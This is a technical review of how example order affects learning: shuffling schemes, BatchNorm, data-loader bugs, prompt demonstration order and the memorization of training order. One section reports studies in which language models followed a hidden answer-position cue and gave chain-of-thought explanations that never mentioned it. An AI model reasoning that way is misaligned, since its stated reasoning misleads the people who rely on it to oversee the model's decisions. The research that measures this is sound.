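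Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, tested this limit on a simulated animal that ignored the pictures and favored whichever side had recently paid off. They expected capping runs at three to make its choices less one-sided, but in most settings the cap produced more long runs of choices on one side than fully random sequences did. In some settings, the simulated animal also earned 2–3% fewer rewards. The study used no real animals, so it mainly shows that a rule meant to remove one bias can strengthen another.

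Gellermann's rules make sense for short sessions with a subject whose likely habits are known. They are a poor guide for training neural networks, because evolution and gradient descent can favor any regularity that raises the score, including one the rules created. A long random order is safer, and it roughly satisfies most of the rules anyway.

Early advice on neural networks came close to making this mistake. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recommended shuffling so that successive examples rarely or never belong to the same class, because a network learns fastest from unexpected examples. With two classes, never repeating a class means strict alternation, the schedule that the food-and-poison networks exploited. A network could use the alternation directly only if it kept memory between examples, as a recurrent network can.

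### With replacement, one shuffle or many

There are three common ways to choose the next example. *Sampling with replacement* draws from the whole dataset at every step, so an example can come up twice before another comes up once. A *single shuffle* puts the data in random order once and repeats that order every epoch. *Random reshuffling* draws a new order for each epoch. Sampling with replacement is the easiest to analyze, but it misses about 37% of the examples in a dataset after as many draws as there are examples.

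Bottou (2009), in *Curiously Fast Convergence of some Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms*, compared the three by training a linear classifier on 781,265 news documents and measuring the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. If the gap after $t$ steps is proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ means faster progress.

| Method | Measured $\alpha$ | Gap after doubling the number of steps |
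|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 1.00 | 50% of what it was |
| Single shuffle | 1.84 | 28% |
| Random reshuffling | 2.01 | 25% |

The exponent for a single shuffle depended on which shuffle was used, while the exponent for reshuffling was stable. Bottou had no proof that either method would beat sampling with replacement, and asked what could be proved.

*Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs* (HaoChen and Sra, 2018) assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction, and that its curvature changes smoothly. With $n$ examples and $T$ steps, the gap under reshuffling then shrinks at the rate $1/T^2 + n^3/T^3$, compared with $1/T$ for sampling with replacement. Ignoring constants, reshuffling is better once $T$ exceeds $n^{1.5}$, which is $\sqrt n$ epochs, or 100 epochs for 10,000 examples.

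*Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) proves that, in the worst case, reshuffling beats sampling with replacement only when the number of epochs exceeds the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In its experiments, sampling with replacement sometimes did about as well as reshuffling even when the number of epochs was 50% higher than the condition number.

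These results left open whether reshuffling could be worse than sampling with replacement in a short run. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that it can't be, in the sense that its guaranteed rate is never worse, as long as the loss on every example is convex and smooth. Up to constant factors, the expected gap after $K$ epochs is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta n K} + c\,\eta\,\sigma_\star^2,$$

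where $c = 1$ for sampling with replacement, and $c$ is the smaller of $\eta n L$ and 1 for reshuffling.

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature, and $\sigma_\star^2$ measures how much the examples' gradients disagree at the best weights. The first term, which is the same for both methods, reflects the distance still to cover. The second is noise from using one example at a time, and its multiplier $c$ is never larger for reshuffling than for sampling with replacement. Liu's first version required a step size of at most $1/(6L)$. An extended version, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026), allows any step size below $2/L$ and proves nearly matching lower bounds, so the comparison isn't just a result of loose upper bounds.

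The guarantee is weaker than the word "dominates" suggests. With a million examples, the multiplier falls below one only if the step size is less than a millionth of $1/L$, far smaller than normal. At ordinary step sizes, the theory guarantees only that reshuffling does no harm. It predicts a gain when steps shrink during training, as Bottou's did. The theory also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and in LeDoux's modular addition experiment a repeated order succeeded where fresh shuffling failed. Still, reshuffling is a sensible default, since it uses every example equally often and adds almost no overhead. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) notes that it is also the more common practice with Adam, a popular optimizer.

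### Orders better than random

A random order can still put several similar examples together and pull the weights in one direction for a while. Suppose four examples have gradients of +2, +1, −1 and −2 after subtracting their average. In that order, the running totals are 2, 3, 2 and 0. In the order +2, −2, +1, −1, they are 2, 0, 1 and 0, so the weights stay closer to the path they would follow using the full dataset's gradient. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) explains that gradient descent can converge faster if the average over consecutive gradients approaches the full gradient more quickly.

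*GraB* (2022), short for gradient balancing, searches for such an order during training. It subtracts an estimate of the average from each gradient as it arrives, then gives the result whichever sign, plus or minus, keeps the running total small. In the next epoch, examples with a plus go first and those with a minus go last, in reverse order. GraB beat random reshuffling on four small tasks, including image classification with LeNet and fine-tuning a tiny version of BERT. An order found in a single epoch and kept fixed also did well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good order rather than from changing it.

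GraB works best with a separate gradient for each example, which most training programs don't keep. Ordering whole batches instead leaves fewer items to balance. Since the theoretical gain depends on the cube root of the number of items, using batches of 64 examples would reduce it to about a quarter.

If two classes have opposite gradients, a perfectly balanced order alternates between them, so a network that keeps a memory between examples could learn to predict the class from the order instead of the content. Anyone who uses such an order should be wary of combining it with this kind of network, and should measure accuracy on separate, randomly ordered data.

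### The sawtooth in the training loss

When data is randomly reshuffled every epoch, the training loss often drops at the start of an epoch and then rises gradually until the next one, producing a sawtooth curve. One likely cause is that the time since the network last trained on an example grows over the epoch. The example at position $j$ was equally likely to be at any of the $n$ positions in the previous epoch, so on average about $n/2 + j$ steps have passed since the network last trained on it. That is about half an epoch for the first examples and one and a half epochs for the last. If the network partly forgets examples in the meantime, its loss will be lowest at the start of each epoch.

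With a single shuffle, the gap between repeats of an example is always exactly one epoch, and when sampling with replacement it averages one epoch at every step, so neither should produce the sawtooth. The sawtooth doesn't mean that the network has learned to predict the order. A sudden drop in loss at the start of the second epoch comes from the network meeting examples it has already trained on, and doesn't mean that it has just learned something general. In both cases, loss on held-out data is a better guide to what the network has learned.

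The fixed class counts discussed earlier create another, smaller regularity. If a balanced dataset of cats and dogs yields more cats than dogs in the first half of an epoch, it must yield more dogs than cats in the second half, when recent weight updates have biased the network toward cats.

### Why a fixed order can destabilize BatchNorm

Shuffling only once causes a more serious problem with BatchNorm, because each example is batched with the same examples in every epoch. Wu, Yun and Sra (2023) showed in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* that the network then fits a version of the data distorted by that grouping.

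For example, suppose two cats have values −2 and −1, two dogs have values 1 and 2, and the batch size is two. As before, BatchNorm turns the two values in each batch into −1 and +1. If each batch has one cat and one dog, all cats become −1 and all dogs +1, so the feature separates them perfectly. If the cats share one batch and the dogs the other, each class gets one −1 and one +1, and the feature becomes useless. This is one of the three possible pairings, so if the data is shuffled only once, there is a one-in-three chance that the model trains on useless values in every epoch. If the data is reshuffled each epoch, every run gets useful pairings in about two-thirds of its epochs.

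If the network predicts −1 for cats and +1 for dogs by multiplying the value by a single weight, the weight with the lowest squared error is 1 for the useful pairings and 0 for the useless one. Reshuffling leads to the average over the pairings, 2/3, as Wu, Yun and Sra prove for a single feature. So reshuffling doesn't remove the distortion in this example, but it keeps the result from depending on one unlucky draw.

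They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with up to three layers and BatchNorm as the only nonlinearity. With a single shuffle, the loss of the deeper networks, calculated with statistics from the whole training set, repeatedly diverged, but with reshuffling it didn't. Changing the learning rate, momentum or batch size didn't solve the problem. More realistic networks, including a pretrained ResNet18, didn't diverge, but they trained more slowly with a single shuffle in the later stages. The proofs cover only BatchNorm applied directly to the inputs, so they only partly explain the results for deeper networks.

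Reshuffling can't prevent single-class batches when batches are small. With two equally common classes, half of batches of two contain only one class, as do one in eight batches of four and fewer than one in 100 batches of eight. These batches cause the same problem as the earlier test batch of two clear dogs. Larger batches make single-class batches less likely, and normalizing each example separately avoids the problem.

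### Shuffle buffers

If the computer can fetch any example directly, a program only has to shuffle a list of their numbers. Large datasets often sit in files that are much faster to read from start to finish, and programs then shuffle them approximately with a *shuffle buffer*. The `shuffle` method in TensorFlow's data library works this way. With a buffer of 10,000, it

1. reads the first 10,000 examples into memory;
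2. picks one at random and passes it to training;
3. fills the empty place with the next example from the file;
4. repeats the last two steps until the file ends, then empties the buffer in random order.

An example can therefore come out at most 9,999 places early. It can come out much later, but it waits 10,000 steps in the buffer on average, so its average output position is close to its original one.

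Suppose a file has a million examples sorted into two equal classes, and the shuffle buffer holds 10,000 examples at a time. The first example of the second class, number 500,001, enters the buffer only after 490,001 others have left. With batches of 256, the first 1,914 batches therefore contain only the first class.

The changeover is also quick. After $s$ more steps, the first class makes up about $e^{-s/10{,}000}$ of the buffer, a share that halves every 6,900 steps. Both classes exceed 10% of the buffer for only about 22,000 steps, or 2% of the epoch. Even after this shuffling, predicting that each label matches the previous one would be right about 99% of the time. Even a buffer of 100,000 examples would delay the second class until about step 400,000.

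The reliable solution is to shuffle the whole dataset once before writing the file. The buffer then only has to vary an order that is already random.

### Shards and parallel loading

Large datasets are usually split into many files, or *shards*. A program can shuffle the order of the shards in each epoch, read several at once, and pass the mixture through a buffer. This helps only partly with sorted data. If the million sorted examples fill 100 shards of 10,000, each shard contains a single class. A program that reads ten random shards at a time will typically draw between 35% and 65% of its examples from the first class, and that mix can persist for tens of thousands of steps. Shuffling the examples before writing the shards gives every shard nearly the same mix, but examples from the same shard will still tend to end up in the same batches because they are read at around the same time.

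Training programs usually prepare data in several *worker* processes, and mistakes with random numbers can undo the shuffling without an error message. Workers may start as copies of the same program, including any random-number generator stored with the dataset. Four workers can then apply the same sequence of "random" crops to four different batches, and repeat it in every epoch. Since version 1.9, the PyTorch library has given each worker a different seed for NumPy's shared generator, but this doesn't affect a generator created inside the dataset.

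Another bug turns random reshuffling into a single shuffle. PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which divides data among several GPUs, uses the same order in every epoch unless the training program calls `set_epoch` before each one. Repeating the order could cause the BatchNorm problem that Wu, Yun and Sra found.

All the GPUs need to use the same shuffled list and take different parts of it. If eight GPUs each shuffle the list with a different seed and take an eighth, an example has a $(7/8)^8$, or 34%, chance of being left out of the epoch, while others appear several times. With streaming data, if nobody divides the stream among four workers, each reads all of it, and the network may receive the same batch four times in a row.

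### Choosing a procedure

The first decision, made before any shuffling, is what must be new in the test set. If a medical model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's scans should go on the same side of the split. Even with only two scans per patient, if a random 80% of scans go to training, about 80% of the test scans will come from patients who also have a scan in training. Sessions, recording blocks and source documents should each be kept on one side too if they leave traces in the inputs. In scikit-learn, a common Python library, `train_test_split` shuffles individual rows by default, whereas `GroupKFold` keeps each group together.

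A model that will predict the future should be tested on data from after the training period, ideally with a gap between the two. In the Electricity data, each label depends on the previous 24 hours of prices, so a gap of at least 48 records would keep the first test labels from depending on training prices. `TimeSeriesSplit` can make splits like this. After the split, it is usually fine to shuffle the training examples. If the model needs them in sequence, the program can shuffle whole sequences and keep the order within each.

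For data that haven't been recorded yet, randomizing the order of the classes beforehand is better than cleaning up the recordings afterwards, which can distort the signal. Razmara, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* that sweat causes slow EEG drift at frequencies up to 0.5 Hz, but that filtering out everything below 0.3–0.5 Hz can shift the apparent timing of real brain responses.

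Balanced batches are useful when a class is rare. If 1% of examples are positive, 72% of random batches of 32 contain none. But drawing both classes equally often teaches the network that they are equally common. To correct a predicted probability, one can multiply its odds by 1/99, which turns 90% into about 8%. Test data should keep the class proportions expected in use, and if a model processes test examples jointly, its batches shouldn't be balanced using the labels. Single-source batches suit contrastive training when the model could otherwise infer the answer from the source, as long as they don't contain too many false negatives.

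A random seed is often not enough to reproduce an order, which can also depend on the buffer size, the number of workers and GPUs, the list of shards, and the library version. The simplest record is the sequence of example numbers as they reach the network, with the batch boundaries marked. For a million examples, this takes about four megabytes per epoch. The record also lets a researcher run the blind baselines on the actual label stream, which would reveal the failed buffer immediately. Comparisons between training methods need several recorded orders, because Sweeney found that a single shuffle of each dataset could reverse the average result.

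## Do language models use the order and make-up of the examples in a prompt?

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. These examples, called *demonstrations*, are questions with their answers, and they come before the question the model has to answer. Their order is part of the input, and using it is sometimes right. In a story or a set of instructions, for example, order carries meaning, and a later correction should override an earlier statement.

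Using the order of the examples is a fault only when the task doesn't depend on the order. If someone shows a model four film reviews labeled positive or negative and asks about a fifth, the right answer is the same for all 24 orders of the first four, so a model whose answer changes with the order is relying on how the examples are presented.

Whether the mix of labels is informative depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose three of the four reviews are positive. If they are random draws from the same source as the fifth, they are weak evidence that positive reviews are common there. Someone who started with no idea of the proportion would put the chance of another positive at $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or 2/3. That is a reason to lean toward "positive" on an unclear review, but not to ignore the words of a clear one. If the researcher chose the mix, it is not evidence of how common positive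 reviews are.

### Early results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described two ways the examples in a prompt distort a model's answers. The model tends to give the answer that occurs most often among the examples (*majority-label bias*) and to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*). They tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, using ten sets of four examples in every possible order. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

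In a prompt with only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did. When three positive demonstrations came before one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. The mix of labels can't explain that, because most of the demonstrations were positive.

The model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, however. With one prompt, it was often wrong because it gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Raising the cutoff to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. That prompt had mostly changed where the cutoff needed to be, and the model's ranking of the reviews still reflected their content.

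*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found no order of examples that works well in general. The researchers tested all 24 orders of two positive and two negative reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

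Even the ranking of label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, varied between models. A uniform preference for the last label therefore can't fully explain the effect of order, because it would have made the same patterns good or bad for every model. On some tasks, accuracy varied less in larger models. On SST-2, its standard deviation was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter version and 0.6 for the largest. But on Subj, where the task is to separate subjective from objective sentences, it was 7.3 points for the largest.

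### When the answer is always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before each answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often chose (A) on new questions too. Even when (A) was wrong, they argued for it in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

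This design combines majority-label and recency bias, since (A) is both the most common answer and the most recent one. A person who had noticed the pattern might also guess (A) when unsure, so following it isn't necessarily irrational. But the model's reasoning is misleading, because anyone who read it would think the content of the question had decided the answer.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including reasoning models, which think at length before answering. They put the correct answer first in one version of each question and second in another, then compared the accuracies. The pattern had a moderate effect on both reasoning and ordinary models, and neither kind mentioned it often.

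A difference between the two versions doesn't prove that the demonstrations caused it. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests with images, many models relied on cues such as position even when the demonstrations were unbiased or absent. For models not trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, biased demonstrations didn't significantly widen the gap. An always-(A) experiment therefore needs a control in which the demonstrations' correct answers are spread evenly across the options.

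Models acknowledge cues somewhat more often when the cues are more visible. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square beside the correct answer in each demonstration and beside a possibly wrong option in the test question. When the square changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the square's influence 25% of the time. A Gemini reasoning model did so 35% of the time, and the best non-reasoning model 3%.

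In a more recent experiment, commercial models barely followed the position pattern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three demonstrations of medical questions whose correct answer was always (B). Following the pattern would have raised accuracy when (B) was correct and lowered it when (B) was wrong. Instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 7 points when (B) was correct and rose by 1 to 10 points when it was wrong. The models wrongly chose (B) at most 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but that doesn't indicate unfaithful reasoning, because position had almost no influence on their answers. A longer run of demonstrations might have had a stronger effect.

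### How much order matters in newer models

Reordering the examples in a prompt now usually changes accuracy by a few points instead of tens of points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. They tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each. In the classification tasks, each set had the same number of examples from every class. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. For GPT-5 Nano, the standard deviation from reordering was 2.3 points.

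The comparison with 2021 is rough, because these prompts contained 8 to 28 demonstrations and many of the tasks were different. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five orders of each set of demonstrations on two models with 14 billion parameters. With more demonstrations, order mattered less for classification but more for reasoning problems. This may be because a worked solution can build on the ones before it, so order may affect how well the model learns the content.

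*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, depends on the position of the correct option. Li, Li and colleagues placed the correct answer at (A) for every question, then at (B), (C) and (D). The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for a chain of thought. None of these runs used a special reasoning mode.

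| Model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | No demonstrations, step by step | Five demonstrations, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Adding demonstrations without reasoning greatly increased the difference for the smallest model and for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li, Li and colleagues point out that some letters may be the correct answer more often than others in these demonstrations. Repeating the test with a balanced set would show whether the models were copying that imbalance. Step-by-step reasoning mostly reduced the difference, though not for GPT-5.2 with five demonstrations.

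They also conclude that models with a reasoning mode are nearly immune to position bias. On the multiple-choice task, that conclusion is based on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. The bias was often larger in languages other than English. With step-by-step prompting, the difference for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

Repetition can still override content in strong models when the pattern is part of the task itself. In *Pattern over Pixels* (2026), models wrote code to match an image in which one of several similar elements differed from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated that one card was about 118% of the normal width, which would round to the correct 120%, but then used 100% because that fitted the pattern. Raising ChatGPT-5.3's reasoning effort to an intermediate level cut the rate of such errors from 93.2% to about 40%. Repetition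 in a design is often useful evidence, unlike the order of independent demonstrations, but the model was wrong to follow it over a difference it had already detected.

### Several questions in one prompt

People often ask a language model several questions at once to save time and money. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can put all the questions in one prompt, ask them one by one in a single conversation, or start a new conversation for each. In the first two cases, the model's earlier answers become part of the input for later ones, forming a label stream that nobody has checked for correctness.

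*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers affects a model's new judgments. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90% of the answers were "yes" or 90% were "no". The history changed the proportion of "no" answers by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items on which the model gave inconsistent answers when it judged them alone.

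The direction of this effect is uncertain. Temkit describes it as a pull toward the earlier verdicts, but the average bias score is −0.054, and the paper defines a positive score as a shift toward them. About 7% of the answers were also unreadable, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favorable assumption about them. The experiment is better evidence that history can change a verdict than that models copy earlier verdicts.

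Recency doesn't appear to explain the result. Five one-sided exchanges had the same effect wherever they occurred in a conversation of 50, and a history of five had as much effect as one of 50. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the influence completely. Mixing items likely to get "yes" with items likely to get "no" uses fewer resources, but Temkit found that even a balanced history moved verdicts toward "no".

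Putting many items in one prompt also has effects unrelated to copying. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that reasoning models reason less about each question when several share a prompt, which saves computation and can prevent overthinking. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), o4-mini answered 93% of single math problems correctly but only 27% when a prompt contained three. The three-problem prompt also contained a formatting instruction, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of grouping alone.

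Asking the model to be careful doesn't reliably fix its sensitivity to order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranged inputs of 2,000 items in several orders and tested three changes to the prompt on three models. The change that helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most had mixed effects across orders, and another lowered overall accuracy for all three models. When the differences between orders shrank, it was sometimes partly because accuracy fell on the orders that had worked best.

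A simple way to check whether order and grouping affect a model's answers is to ask the same questions in a different order, and again one at a time. This matters for benchmarks that group questions for speed. *UNICBench* (2026), for example, gives a model all the questions about a document together and requires the answers in sequence. Even if every model gets the same order, some may lose more accuracy from it than others.

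### How training sequences shape in-context learning

Models learn during training which parts of a prompt to use, so how developers sample training sequences matters. Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labeled images and then a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels in its weights or look up the answer in the sequence.

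In the sequences that Chan and colleagues call "bursty", the class of the final image appeared three times among the eight examples. If every other class had appeared only once, the network could have answered correctly by copying the most common label, without looking at any image. To prevent this, they made a second class appear three times as well, so that guessing one of the two repeated labels would be right only half of the time.

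Even with the second class, a network can narrow about 1,600 possible labels to two by counting labels. Guessing among 1,600 labels gives a loss of $\ln 1600 \approx 7.4$, while guessing between two gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so counting achieves most of the possible reduction in loss on these sequences. The network has to use the images to choose between the remaining two labels.

The final test removed this advantage. It used two new classes with four examples each, assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, and allowed only those two labels as answers, so a network could not beat 50% by counting labels or remembering them. The networks learned more from context when more of their training sequences were bursty and when there were more classes. In most experiments they became worse at recalling labels from their weights, but they kept both abilities when some classes were much more common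 than others, as some words are in natural language.

Different strategies can lead to different answers. Suppose that in training cats always have the label 7, dogs 4, birds 2 and fish 9. The network then sees a prompt with the labelled pictures bird 2, bird 2, cat 7, dog 4 and fish 9, followed by a new picture of a cat. In a second version, the cat in the prompt has the label 4 and the dog has the label 7.

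| Strategy | Usual labels | Cat and dog labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most common label | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the last label | 9 | 9 |
| Find the matching picture and copy its label | 7 | 4 |
| Recall the label from training if it appears in the prompt | 7 | 7 |

The first version separates copying the most common label from matching by content. The exchange is meant to separate matching from memory, which the first version can't do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used similar tests on small transformers and found that the last strategy in the table, which they call *context-constrained in-weights learning*, eventually became dominant.

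Their training sequences contained two labeled images and a third image of the same class as one of them, so the correct label was always one of the two shown. Early in training, the networks matched images and copied the label from the context. Later they used the label they had learned for that class, provided that it appeared in the context. When the correct label appeared beside the wrong image, they still chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did little better than chance when the correct label was absent.

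These networks had learned content, since they recognized the characters. But they could use that knowledge only with the help of the label set, which the training rule had guaranteed in every sequence. A test that also guaranteed the label set would have made their memory look more complete than it was. Singh and colleagues found that the networks kept copying labels from the context if the final image was identical to an earlier image, rather than another drawing of the same character.

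Both experiments show what sampling can do in small networks with artificial sequences, but they don't measure how much of a commercial model's behavior it explains. Ordinary text is also bursty, because a rare name tends to occur several times in one article. Developers add further structure when they join separate documents into one training sequence.

### Reducing the effect of order

The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of demonstrations for each label and shuffle them for each question. Equal numbers remove the majority label, and shuffling keeps recency bias from favoring the same class throughout a test. The order of the demonstrations can still cause a wrong answer to any single question, so this makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't make the model more reliable.

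Another option is to search for a good order. Li, Wang and colleagues tried 128 orders on labeled development questions and kept the best one. On the test questions, it was 99% as accurate as the order that turned out to be best for classification, and over 95% as accurate for tasks with free-form answers. About 250 development questions were enough. But the best order for one set of math problems was no better than average on another, and the 250 labeled examples may be more useful for something else.

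Lu and colleagues avoided needing labels by having the model generate unlabeled examples. One of their methods favors orders that lead the model to predict each label about equally often on these examples. On SST-2, it raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. Like TIM's entropy reward, the method assumes the classes are roughly equal in size, so it could choose a worse order when one class is rare.

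*Calibration* corrects the model's probabilities and leaves the prompt alone. Zhao and colleagues replaced the test question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each label. They then divided the model's probabilities for real questions by these values:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_c \; \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(\text{N/A})}.$$

In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Calibration corrects for this bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of being positive then scores $0.60/0.618 \approx 0.97$ for positive and $0.40/0.382 \approx 1.05$ for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy at classifying news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. Lu and colleagues also found that calibration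 greatly improved accuracy, but the differences between example orders remained large.

Calibration is harder to apply to current systems. It requires access to label probabilities, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent methods mostly assume each label is a single token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. If the demonstrations change with every question, the correction has to change too, which *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) considers impractical when computing resources are limited. *Batch calibration*, a method in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs. Each prediction then depends again on the other inputs in its batch, and a batch that does contain mostly one class can look biased.

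Averaging over several orders works even when the model returns only text. *PageRecall* (2026) used a system that chose the last option, (D), too often. Asking each question with the options in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92% on 50 test questions. Four answers changed on the test set and two on a separate development set, all for the better. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt, all six would help once in 64 tries, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

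Averaging over every order quickly becomes impractical as demonstrations are added, because four have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. Rotating the list puts each demonstration in every position once and needs only as many runs as there are demonstrations, but it mostly keeps the same neighbors together.

**Order-invariant attention** changes the model so that the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect its output. A transformer combines information through *attention*, a weighted sum over parts of the text, and reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. Order still affects the result because each part of the text has a position number and, in most language models, can use only what came before it. Swapping two demonstrations leaves the output the same, apart from rounding, if every demonstration starts from the same position number and can't use the others, while the final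 question can use them all.

Another paper titled *Order Matters* (2024) describes a related method, which it attributes to Zhang and colleagues. The method replaces one prompt containing $n$ demonstrations with $n$ parallel prompts containing one each. Combining the results symmetrically makes the order of the demonstrations irrelevant. Neither approach removes majority-label bias, because three positive demonstrations still outnumber one negative. Both also prevent a demonstration from building on an earlier one, which could hurt performance on reasoning problems, and neither suits tasks where the order carries meaning.

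## What do language models retain of their training order?

The order of the examples in a prompt stops mattering when the conversation ends, but the order of the training data can leave lasting traces in a model's weights. *Training-order recency* means how late in training a model last saw a piece of information. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

- Someone who examines a trained model can recover part of its training order.
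- A model can learn to report when in training it saw something.
- A model uses this information even though nobody trained it to.

There is strong evidence that training order can be recovered from language models, including models pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The evidence that models can report the order comes only from fine-tuning, and the evidence that they use it unprompted comes from artificial training schedules.

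### Does a model remember recent text better?

A language model sees most passages only once or twice during pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. If later updates overwrite earlier ones, the model should memorize text from the end of training better than text from the beginning.

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models, reports a test of whether a sequence's place in the training order affects whether a model memorizes it. The developers had recorded the exact order of the training data. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random at a constant rate. They concluded that order had little effect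 on memorization, and that moving a sensitive text to the beginning or end of training doesn't prevent a model from memorizing it.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same family of models and found that order did matter. They measured the log-probability a model gives to a whole sequence, and asked how much of its improvement came from training on that sequence. If $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability at step $c$ of sequences that the model trained on at step $g$, and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ is the average for held-out text, their estimate is

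$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

The first bracket is how much the model improved on the trained sequences since just before it saw them. The second is how much it improved on held-out text over the same period, which reflects general progress. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent batches, and many earlier batches no longer had a statistically detectable effect.

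Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this. It was high early in training, so each batch changed the weights a lot, but later batches soon overwrote the change. As the learning rate fell, each new batch had a smaller immediate effect, but the effect lasted longer. They didn't retrain the models with other learning rates, so this remains a hypothesis.

The two results are compatible because the Pythia test could easily miss a small effect. Suppose the probability of the correct next token rises from 20% to 21%, while another token has a probability of 40%. The text has become more likely, but the model still produces the wrong token. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) thinks this strict standard probably hid the effect of order. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that exact copying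 lags behind gradual memorization. Much of the token-by-token memorization in Pythia happened before step 20,000 of 143,000, but halfway through training only about half of the memorized samples could pass the 32-token test.

The comparison with a Poisson distribution is also insensitive to slow trends, because it uses the number of memorized sequences in each batch but not the order of the batches. If the expected number rose steadily from 4.5 per batch at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, a 22% increase, the variance of the counts would be about 5.08 instead of 5, and they would still look almost perfectly Poisson. The Pythia result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on exact copying, but not against a modest one.

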